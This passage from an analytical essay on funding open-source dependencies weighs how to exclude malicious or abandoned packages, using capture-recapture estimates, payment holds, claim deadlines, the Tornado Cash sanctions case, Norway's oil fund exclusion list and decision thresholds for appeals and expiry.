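| Snyk (1,545) and Phylum (7,311) | 16 | about 665,000 |
| Backstabber's Knife (4,953) and Mal-PyPI (2,915) | 1,348 | about 11,000 |

If all four pairs were independent samples of the same population, the totals would be similar. The last total is certainly too low, since Zhou and colleagues had collected 23,425 malicious packages themselves. They think academic lists overlap so much because researchers reuse the industry's findings. The estimate of 665,000 may be far too high, because two companies that watch different registries or look for different tricks will rarely find the same package.

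Phylum's list contains 17% of Tianwen's packages and 1% of Snyk's. If it were independent of the other two industry lists, it would contain about the same share of each.

With three lists, a funder can check whether two of them are independent by looking only at packages on the third. Suppose list C contains 12 packages from the graph. Five are also on both A and B, one is on A only, one is on B only, and five are on neither. The odds ratio is

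(both × neither) / (A only × B only) = (5 × 5) / (1 × 1) = 25

If the lists were independent, the ratio would be about 1. The numbers are very small, but a split this lopsided in the same direction would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. A and B probably tend to find the same packages, which makes the estimate of 19 too low. C has also raised the number of known bad packages to 21.

The usual remedy is to merge the two dependent lists and compare the result with the third. A and B together have 16 packages, C has 12, and seven are on both C and the merged list. Chapman's formula then gives a total of about 27, which leaves about six unfound. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* used the same remedy for breast cancer data from three sources. One pair of sources implied 958 patients, while the other pairs implied 814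 and 766. The odds ratio for the first pair was 0.52, so patients in one source were less likely to be in the other. Merging those two sources lowered the estimate to 803.

Copying between lists is harder to correct. More than half of the new npm reports that reach OpenSSF's database each month come from GitHub, so comparing the two lists would partly compare GitHub with itself. In the small example, if B had copied three of its six shared packages from A, B would have found only seven packages itself, three of them shared, and the estimate would rise from 19 to 25.

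*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) studied this problem in records of drug users in England, where courts refer people to treatment. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps between sources perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. The data could not show which model was right, so the researchers recommend first working out how cases move between the sources. A funder can do some of this with OpenSSF's records, which show where each report came from.

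Capture–recapture also can't count packages that no list had any chance of including. In January 2024, every malware list would have omitted xz-utils, so comparing them would have given no hint of it. The method is most informative about ordinary malware, but lists miss many of those packages too. In a three-month trial of PyGuard, Guo and colleagues found 219 new malicious packages on PyPI, which users downloaded 39,420 times.

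### How long detection takes

People usually discover attacks on popular packages within hours, as they did with chalk and axios. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript programs, at 22:32 UTC. Someone alerted npm at 02:44, and npm removed the versions within an hour, according to *Dependency cooldowns*.

Such cases have persuaded many developers to adopt a "cooldown", a delay before they install a new version of a package. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) recounts that William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten attacks and found that eight gave attackers a window of less than a week. With only ten cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a cooldown could have filtered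 out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits three days by default.

Obscure malicious packages can survive much longer. *CHASE* mentions one that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service. It was on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, and people downloaded it 37,100 times. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a back door that an attacker leaves dormant.

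These figures also count only from the publication of malicious code, but an attacker may have had access to the project for weeks or months before that. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) raises this gap and expresses extreme doubt that waiting works. The gap matters to a funder because an attacker who already controls the repository could collect a payment before publishing anything suspicious.

### What a hold period would catch

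A hold period is the time between the decision on an allocation and its payment. Suppose a malicious package goes undetected for D days, and the funder makes its decision at a random moment during that time. A hold of h days then catches the package with probability

h/D if h is less than D, and 1 otherwise

| Case | Time undetected | One week | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, 2025 | about 5 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |
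| xz-utils, 2024 | about 5 weeks | 21% | 88% | 100% |
| Password stealer on PyPI, 2021–24 | about 44 months | 0.5% | 2% | 27% |

It is tempting to conclude from Woodruff's count that a one-week hold would stop eight bad payments in ten. It would probably stop far fewer, because attacks that last longer are more likely to be under way on the day of the decision. Suppose that packages in the graph suffer 100 attacks a year, of which 80 last one day and 20 last 100 days. On a random day, the expected number of active attacks is

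short: 80 × 1/365 ≈ 0.2

long: 20 × 100/365 ≈ 5.5

About 96% of the undetected attacks on any given day are therefore long ones. A one-week hold catches all of the short attacks but only 7% of the long ones, which is about 11% of all undetected attacks. A one-month hold catches about 33%. A one-year hold catches all of them, but only because no attack in this example lasts longer than 100 days.

Most of the short attacks are hijackings, and in these the payment usually still goes to the honest maintainer. A payment hold is more useful if it starts whenever a repository's payment details change. An attacker who breaks in and replaces the wallet address would then have to go unnoticed for another week, while most honest maintainers would never experience the delay.

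*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns rely on other people to install the new version first and discover the problem. If every developer waited, some attacks would take longer to find. Delaying a payment doesn't have this effect, because developers keep installing and inspecting the package during the hold. The funder can also scan the graph again in that time. Vanderlee and Carrera report that since July 2026 PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, so nobody can add files to such a release after the funder scans it.

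At 5% interest, holding the $70,000 for dependencies costs about $67 for a week, $290 for a month and $3,500 for a year. If the five barred packages would receive $208, as in the earlier example with uneven payments, a week's hold must stop about a third of that money to cover its cost, while a month's hold costs more than it could save. A funder who cares more about the rule than the cost might accept a month anyway. A year is hard to justify except for packages with a warning sign, such as a new maintainer or a detector's alert.

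*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* schedules the final allocation for after the following round, a long delay that the organisers had already introduced for other reasons. If they compared the graph with OpenSSF's database on the day of payment, as well as when they built it, they would get several months of new reports with almost no extra work.

A hold is much less useful for detecting abandonment. The strict test in the npm study requires two years of inactivity, so even a year's wait would settle few doubtful cases. Asking the owner to claim the money may give a quicker answer.

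### Claims and unclaimed money

Drips lets a funder send money to any GitHub repository, even if its owner has never heard of Drips. Once an automated task has read the owner's wallet address from the repository, the owner can collect all the accumulated money.

Unclaimed money stays in the repository's Drips account. Drips says it will wait for the owner "forever", although the people who govern the protocol may one day decide to donate unclaimed money to another cause, such as Gitcoin. Because that decision would be theirs, a funder who wants to keep control has to delay sending the money to Drips. Once the money is in a repository's account, adding the repository to the funder's exclusion list may be too late.

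The wrong person could also claim the unclaimed money. The security firm Cantina reviewed Drips' code and reported that someone who reuses a repository's path (the owner and project name in its web address) could seize its Drips account. Cantina rated the problem as medium risk, and Drips acknowledged it. An abandoned project is a natural target because its owner might delete their GitHub account years later. If GitHub made the name available again, a stranger could register it, recreate the repository and claim every payment since the first round.

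Renaming a repository causes a milder version of the problem. Drips' *Handling renamed GitHub repos* tells maintainers to claim the old project and direct all of its funds to the new one. Until they do, payments to the old name stay there and the project looks abandoned.

A deadline for claims would limit all this. Osmosis, a cryptocurrency network, used one when it gave away tokens, as its documentation on Ecosyste.ms describes. Users could claim the full amount for two months. After that, the amount fell steadily to zero over the next four months, and whatever remained went to a community pool. With t as the number of months since the start, the available share was

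1 until t = 2, then (6 − t)/4 until t = 6, and 0 afterwards

Under the same schedule, a maintainer who claimed $140 after four months would receive $70. That seems harsh on a volunteer who was slow to see a message. A funder could instead keep the full amount available for a year, send several reminders and then take back any unclaimed money. A claim doesn't prove that anyone still maintains the software, but the deadline would free unclaimed money for other projects instead of leaving it unused indefinitely.

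The claim is also the funder's first chance to see the wallet, so this is the natural time to check the wallet against sanctions lists and wallets from earlier frauds. The funder can act on a match only if it sees the wallet before sending the money.

### Caps, instalments and recovery

A cap on the first payment limits the loss from a bad package. Suppose again that five barred packages would receive $140, $50, $13, $5 and 14 cents, or $208 in total. If no package can receive more than $50 at first, they collect $118. Gnark-crypto would also have to wait for $90 of its $140, so the organisers should release the remainder after the hold period if no problems have been found. A cap per package would not limit a farmer with ten packages at $14 each. A cap per wallet would catch careless farmers, but not one who uses ten wallets.

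Paying in instalments spreads the risk more evenly. Drips' *Dependency Funding* offers continuous payments, called streams, as an alternative to single donations. If the funder streams $140 over a year and someone exposes the package after five weeks, the funder has lost about $13 and can stop the rest. With a one-month hold followed by a single payment, the whole $140 would be gone. The stream does worse if someone exposes the package in the third week, because the hold would have saved everything. For most packages in the example, a monthly instalment would be about a dollar, which is barely worth collecting.

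Once the money reaches a private wallet, the funder has few ways to recover it. Nobody can reverse an ordinary Ethereum transfer without the recipient's help. The companies that issue some dollar-backed tokens can freeze a wallet, but they generally do this for courts and the police, and are unlikely to do it over $13. The funder can ask for the money back, or deduct it from any later payment due to the same person. An honest maintainer who received money by mistake would probably cooperate. An attacker would not apply again under that name, so the funder can do little more than add the wallet to the exclusion list for later rounds.

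## Who decides what is excluded, and how mistakes are corrected

Someone has to decide on every entry in an exclusion list, even a simple one such as a wallet that an attacker once used. Deep Funding's organisers don't keep an exclusion list, but they already decide which projects enter a round and which jurors' answers count.

### Exclusion in GG24

GG24's 201 new candidates came from an open call and experts' suggestions. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains that the trial's winning model cut them to 80. The operators then removed another 27 under the round's entry rules. The 44 repositories from the trial and Deep Funding's own did not go through either step.

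The model therefore excluded 121 projects, over four times as many as the operators did, although nobody had judged any of the 121 unfit. It was built to predict how jurors would compare 45 well-known repositories. Grow the Pie, an Ethereum analytics project, was excluded because it splits its code into three repositories and none qualified alone. A person reading the application could have considered the three together.

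The organisers had reason to prefer a model because an earlier round for Zuzalu, a network of temporary communities, caused a dispute when it left out some genuine communities. But a rejected applicant can at least question a committee. *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay by a participant in Deep Funding, applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's phrase "the problem of many hands" to funding by algorithm, where developers can blame the data and the people who labelled the data can blame their instructions.

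Humans have more direct power over the jury's answers, which a committee of Andrew Coathup, Conor Svenson and Devansh Mehta accepts or rejects. Any two of them can admit a new member. Coathup and Svenson come from the Dev Tools Guild, one of the three groups whose repositories entered without checks. Mehta helps run the round, in which Deep Funding's own repository is competing for money. All three may therefore have to rule on judgments about projects they are close to, though there is no sign that any of them has favoured a project. The organisers call the committee a stopgap.

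The organisers had 200 comparisons of seeds, each covering two projects, so an average seed appears in about four. Rejecting one comparison therefore removes about a quarter of the evidence about an average seed. Market prices set the payments, so the committee affects the money mainly through traders, who have to guess which answers it will accept. The evaluations become public only when the round ends, too late for an objection to move the prices.

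### The objection from credible neutrality

In the essay *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*, Buterin (2020) sets out four rules for building a system that a large and varied group will accept as fair. The first is not to write specific people or outcomes into the system. The others are to make its workings open to public checking, keep it simple and change it rarely.

A rule that gives two ether (Ethereum's currency) to anyone who mines a block passes the first test. A rule that gives Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code fails it, even if Bob deserves them. An exclusion list also fails, because it singles out packages by name, though those packages lose money rather than gain it. The people who write the list know exactly whom it will hurt, so they could easily use it against a rival, and it is hard to dispel the suspicion that somebody has done so.

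GG24 already breaks the first rule, by favoring particular projects rather than excluding them. Its operators admitted 45 of the 98 seeds without making them compete for a place, and adding their own repository is very close to the example of Bob. Anyone who rejects exclusion lists on principle should object to these admissions as well.

Buterin doesn't go that far. He criticises "neutrality maximalism", the view that anything short of complete neutrality is unacceptable, for leaving many problems unsolved. He also considers it neutral to have a rule that hides any post five people have flagged. That rule produces a list of hidden posts, but its author doesn't choose which posts are on it. The objection is therefore strongest against a list that organisers fill at their own discretion. They could reduce that discretion by publishing a general rule, using only facts that anyone can verify,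 or letting each funder choose its own list.

### Tornado Cash under each kind of list

Tornado Cash, which hides the origin of cryptocurrency, is a hard case for all of these. US authorities said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, a significant part of it by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Its defenders regard it as a privacy tool that criminals also use.

If a funding round publishes a general rule against software designed mainly for crime, whoever applies the rule still has to decide which projects it covers. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers of Tornado Cash, of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The judge considered Tornado Cash a tool for criminals by its nature and design, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Yet 66 organisations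 have asked the US government to drop its case against another developer, Roman Storm. Both sides could accept the rule and still disagree about whether it covers Tornado Cash.

Verifiable facts seem a safer basis for exclusion, and it is easy to check whether a government has sanctioned a project, but sanctions can later be lifted. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the US Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash after a federal appeals court held in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The court reasoned that programs nobody can alter are not "property" the Treasury can sanction.

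The criminal cases continued. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business but reached no verdict on the money laundering and sanctions evasion charges. On 25 August 2026 the judge moved his retrial on those charges to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). His request for an acquittal was still pending.

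The table shows what two simple lists would have done. One bars any project under US sanctions, and the other bars any project if a court has convicted one of its developers over it.

| Date | Event | Sanctions list | Convictions list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2022 | None | Pays | Pays |
| August 2022 | US sanctions | Bars | Pays |
| May 2024 | Pertsev's conviction | Bars | Bars |
| November 2024 | Court rules against the sanctions | Bars | Bars |
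| March 2025 | Treasury lifts the sanctions | Pays | Bars |
| August 2025 | Storm's conviction on one charge | Pays | Bars |

Both lists rest on public facts, but since March 2025 they have produced opposite results for Tornado Cash. Choosing which fact should count is a value judgment. The sanctions list has the clear advantage that a funder subject to US law had to follow it anyway. But it would have kept Tornado Cash out for about four months after the court ruled against the sanctions.

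Neither list distinguishes between writing software and running it. A prosecutor told Storm's judge that merely creating Tornado Cash was not a crime, but that maintaining it could be. The sanctions charge rests on the claim that he kept operating the service after the Treasury sanctioned it, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. The distinction between creating and maintaining software matters to a funder whose money is meant to support maintenance.

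With several lists, each funder's money follows its own rules. If a project has a weight of w, it receives

w × (total money from funders who do not bar it)

GG24's $350,000 comes from two organisations. Suppose one gives $200,000 and bars Tornado Cash, while the other gives $150,000 without barring it. With a weight of 0.01, Tornado Cash would receive $1,500 instead of $3,500.

With separate exclusion lists, neither funder has to accept the other's opinion. But the permissive funder can undo the stricter one's exclusion by sending the project another $2,000, so the stricter funder controls only its own money. Separate lists might not have helped between 2022 and 2025, because sanctions can also bind whoever sends the payments. They also work poorly for malware, because a funder who skipped the malware list would still be paying an attacker. A round could use one shared list for malware and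 legal bans, and let each funder decide about contested uses of software.

### Norway's exclusion list

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil wealth, has kept an exclusion list for much longer and manages far more money. It holds shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries. The fund largely follows market indexes, so companies enter its portfolio without anyone judging their ethics first, much as dependencies enter GG24's graph.

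In November 2004 the Norwegian government set up a Council on Ethics to look for companies that the Government Pension Fund Global should not invest in. A company can be excluded for its products, such as nuclear weapons or coal above certain thresholds, or for its conduct. The conduct criteria in the government's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* include severe environmental damage and gross corruption, and end with a general category for other particularly serious ethical violations. Until late 2025 the Council recommended exclusions and Norges Bank, the central bank, decided on them. The exclusion list has probably held between 150 and 200 companies in recent years. The Council can also recommend readmitting a company, and it publishes that advice.

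In November 2025 parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend this system. European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG* reports that the stated aim was to keep the fund a "broad, global index fund". The Council on Ethics says the fund had become caught up in a political dispute over Norway's policy on Palestine.

The Council still investigates companies under the same criteria, but it now only passes its findings to Norges Bank, which can raise them with the companies as a shareholder. According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the Council intends to keep the same threshold for reporting a company, but its assessments are no longer public. Outsiders can read its advice to readmit a company, but not its case against one that might deserve a new exclusion.

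A government committee proposed a permanent replacement on 15 October 2026. The Council would assess the risk and Norges Bank would choose the response, normally trying to influence a company before excluding it. Exclusions and the reasons for them would stay public, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The committee also wants an exception to the ban on nuclear-weapons producers, for companies in Norwegian-allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Critics attacked this proposal the same day, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Parliament has not yet decided.

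The proposed exception names no company, but anyone with the current list can work out which American and European firms it would readmit. A general rule protects less against favouritism when the people writing it already know whom it will affect. Deep Funding's organisers could reduce this risk by fixing their rules before they know which projects will apply.

Norway's experience also suggests that an exclusion list is easiest to defend while it affects only minor recipients. Excluding a few small companies hardly changes an index fund, unlike excluding the largest ones. In GG24, few people would notice a ban on a $13 dependency, but a ban on Foundry would withhold $11,550 and probably start an argument about the whole list.

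### How much evidence an exclusion needs

Suppose the evidence gives a package a probability p of breaking the round's rules. Paying it is a mistake if it does, and excluding it is a mistake if it doesn't. Call the costs of these mistakes C_pay and C_exclude. Exclusion has the lower expected cost when

p × C_pay > (1 − p) × C_exclude

which means

p > C_exclude / (C_exclude + C_pay)

If wrongly paying a package and wrongly excluding one are equally bad, the threshold for exclusion is a 50% chance that the package belongs on the list. If paying a malicious package is three times as bad as excluding a good one, the threshold falls to 25%. For abandoned packages, it should probably be higher than 50%. If wrongly paying an abandoned package only leaves $13 unclaimed, while wrongly excluding a maintained one deprives a volunteer of $13 and loses some goodwill, the second mistake might be twice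 as bad, which would make the threshold 67%.

A threshold of 25% means that the funder would sometimes exclude packages that are probably innocent. Holding the payment while someone investigates is usually better. Suppose a hold costs C_hold in time and delay, and always reveals the truth. Then the funder should

- pay if p is below C_hold / C_pay
- exclude if p is above 1 − C_hold / C_exclude
- hold the payment if p is anywhere in between.

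If wrongly paying a project costs $300, wrongly excluding it costs $100 and holding its payment costs $10, the funder should hold the payment once the chance that the project should be excluded reaches about 3.3%, and exclude it only when that chance is above 90%. The option to hold payments therefore lets a funder act on much weaker suspicion than if it had to decide immediately, and wait for much stronger evidence before excluding a project.

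The next table applies these thresholds to the yes-or-no question for jurors. As before, five of 5,314 edges are barred, and jurors say yes to half of barred packages and 1% of good ones. Each yes therefore makes the odds that a package is barred 50 times higher (0.5/0.01). The table assumes that jurors make mistakes independently.

| Jurors' answers | Chance that the package is barred | Best action |
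|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% | Pay |
| One yes | 4.5% | Hold |
| One yes and one no | 2.3% | Pay |
| Two yes | 70% | Hold |
| Three yes | 99% | Exclude |

Two agreeing jurors are not quite enough here, although two votes are enough to admit a new member to GG24's committee. The third yes is weaker evidence than the table indicates if the jurors have all read the same AI summary. A link to the malicious code would be better evidence than another vote.

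A hold is worth using only if it costs less than

C_exclude × C_pay / (C_exclude + C_pay)

which is $75 in this example. For a package due $13, where the mistakes might cost $13 and $39, the limit is just under $10. A $50 review by a juror would be too expensive, but leaving the payment until the next round and scanning the package again would probably be worth it.

None of this works for packages that are controversial because of what people use them for. Two jurors can agree on every fact about Tornado Cash and still disagree about funding it, so p has no clear meaning. For such questions, *The Legitimacy Engine* proposes paying 30 to 50 randomly selected people to hear from experts on opposing sides and set the criteria for a round. Paying 40 people $50 an hour for four hours would cost $8,000, or 2.3% of GG24's pool. That seems affordable if the criteria last for several rounds, but too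 much to spend on a single package.

### Notice and appeal

The organisers should tell a package's maintainers about an exclusion before it takes effect, and give them the reason, the evidence and a deadline for replying. If the package looks abandoned, a reply also shows that somebody is still there. If the package is malware, the notice warns the attacker, but this does little harm as long as the organisers have already reported the package to its registry, stopped the payment and saved a copy of the code.

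The people who hear an appeal should not have made the original decision, and they should not profit from it. This would be hard to arrange in GG24. If a Dev Tools Guild project appealed to the current committee, Coathup and Svenson would have to step aside, leaving Mehta to decide alone.

The appellant's competitors should not hear the appeal either. If a group's projects hold 10% of the pool, and the round bars a competitor with 3.3% and divides its money among the rest, the group gains nearly $1,200. A committee member from that group may have no personal stake, but the appellant has good reason to want someone else. Returning the money to the funder would remove this gain and make a successful appeal easier to honour. If the organisers had already divided Foundry's $11,550 among 97 other seeds, they would have to find the same amount again when its appeal succeeded.

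Appeals don't correct wrongful payments, because the recipients have no reason to appeal. They can correct wrongful exclusions, but not reliably. If a maintainer's time is worth $50 an hour, an appeal over $13 is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 16 minutes. Most people who wrongly lose a small payment will never complain, so a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that the exclusion list is accurate.

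A short form and a default in the maintainer's favour would help. If a maintainer answers the notice and the organisers don't respond by their own deadline, the payment could go ahead unless there is a confirmed malware record or a legal ban.

### Expiry

Entries that nobody appeals against need another way to be removed. One safeguard Buterin suggests for an imperfectly neutral system is a time limit, with rewards that fade away unless people explicitly renew them. The organisers could also put a time limit on exclusions, so that each entry expires unless somebody finds a current reason to keep it.

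Suppose a funder bars the roughly 800 edges that may lead to abandoned packages, and 5% of those entries are mistakes. Forty good packages would then lose a total of about $520 a round, or $5,200 over ten rounds. If entries expire every two rounds and each review catches half of the remaining mistakes, the ten-round loss falls to about $2,000.

Different entries need different time limits. An entry for abandonment could last one or two rounds, and one for a hijacked package could end when the maintainer has regained control. An entry based on sanctions needs no expiry date if the organisers check the official list on the day of each payment. Under that rule, Tornado Cash would have become eligible again in March 2025 without anyone reviewing its entry.

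Entries for purpose-built malware are the exception, because an attacker would only have to wait for them to expire. A program could renew these entries automatically as long as the public record stands, and send an entry to a person if the record is withdrawn or a new owner takes over the package's name.
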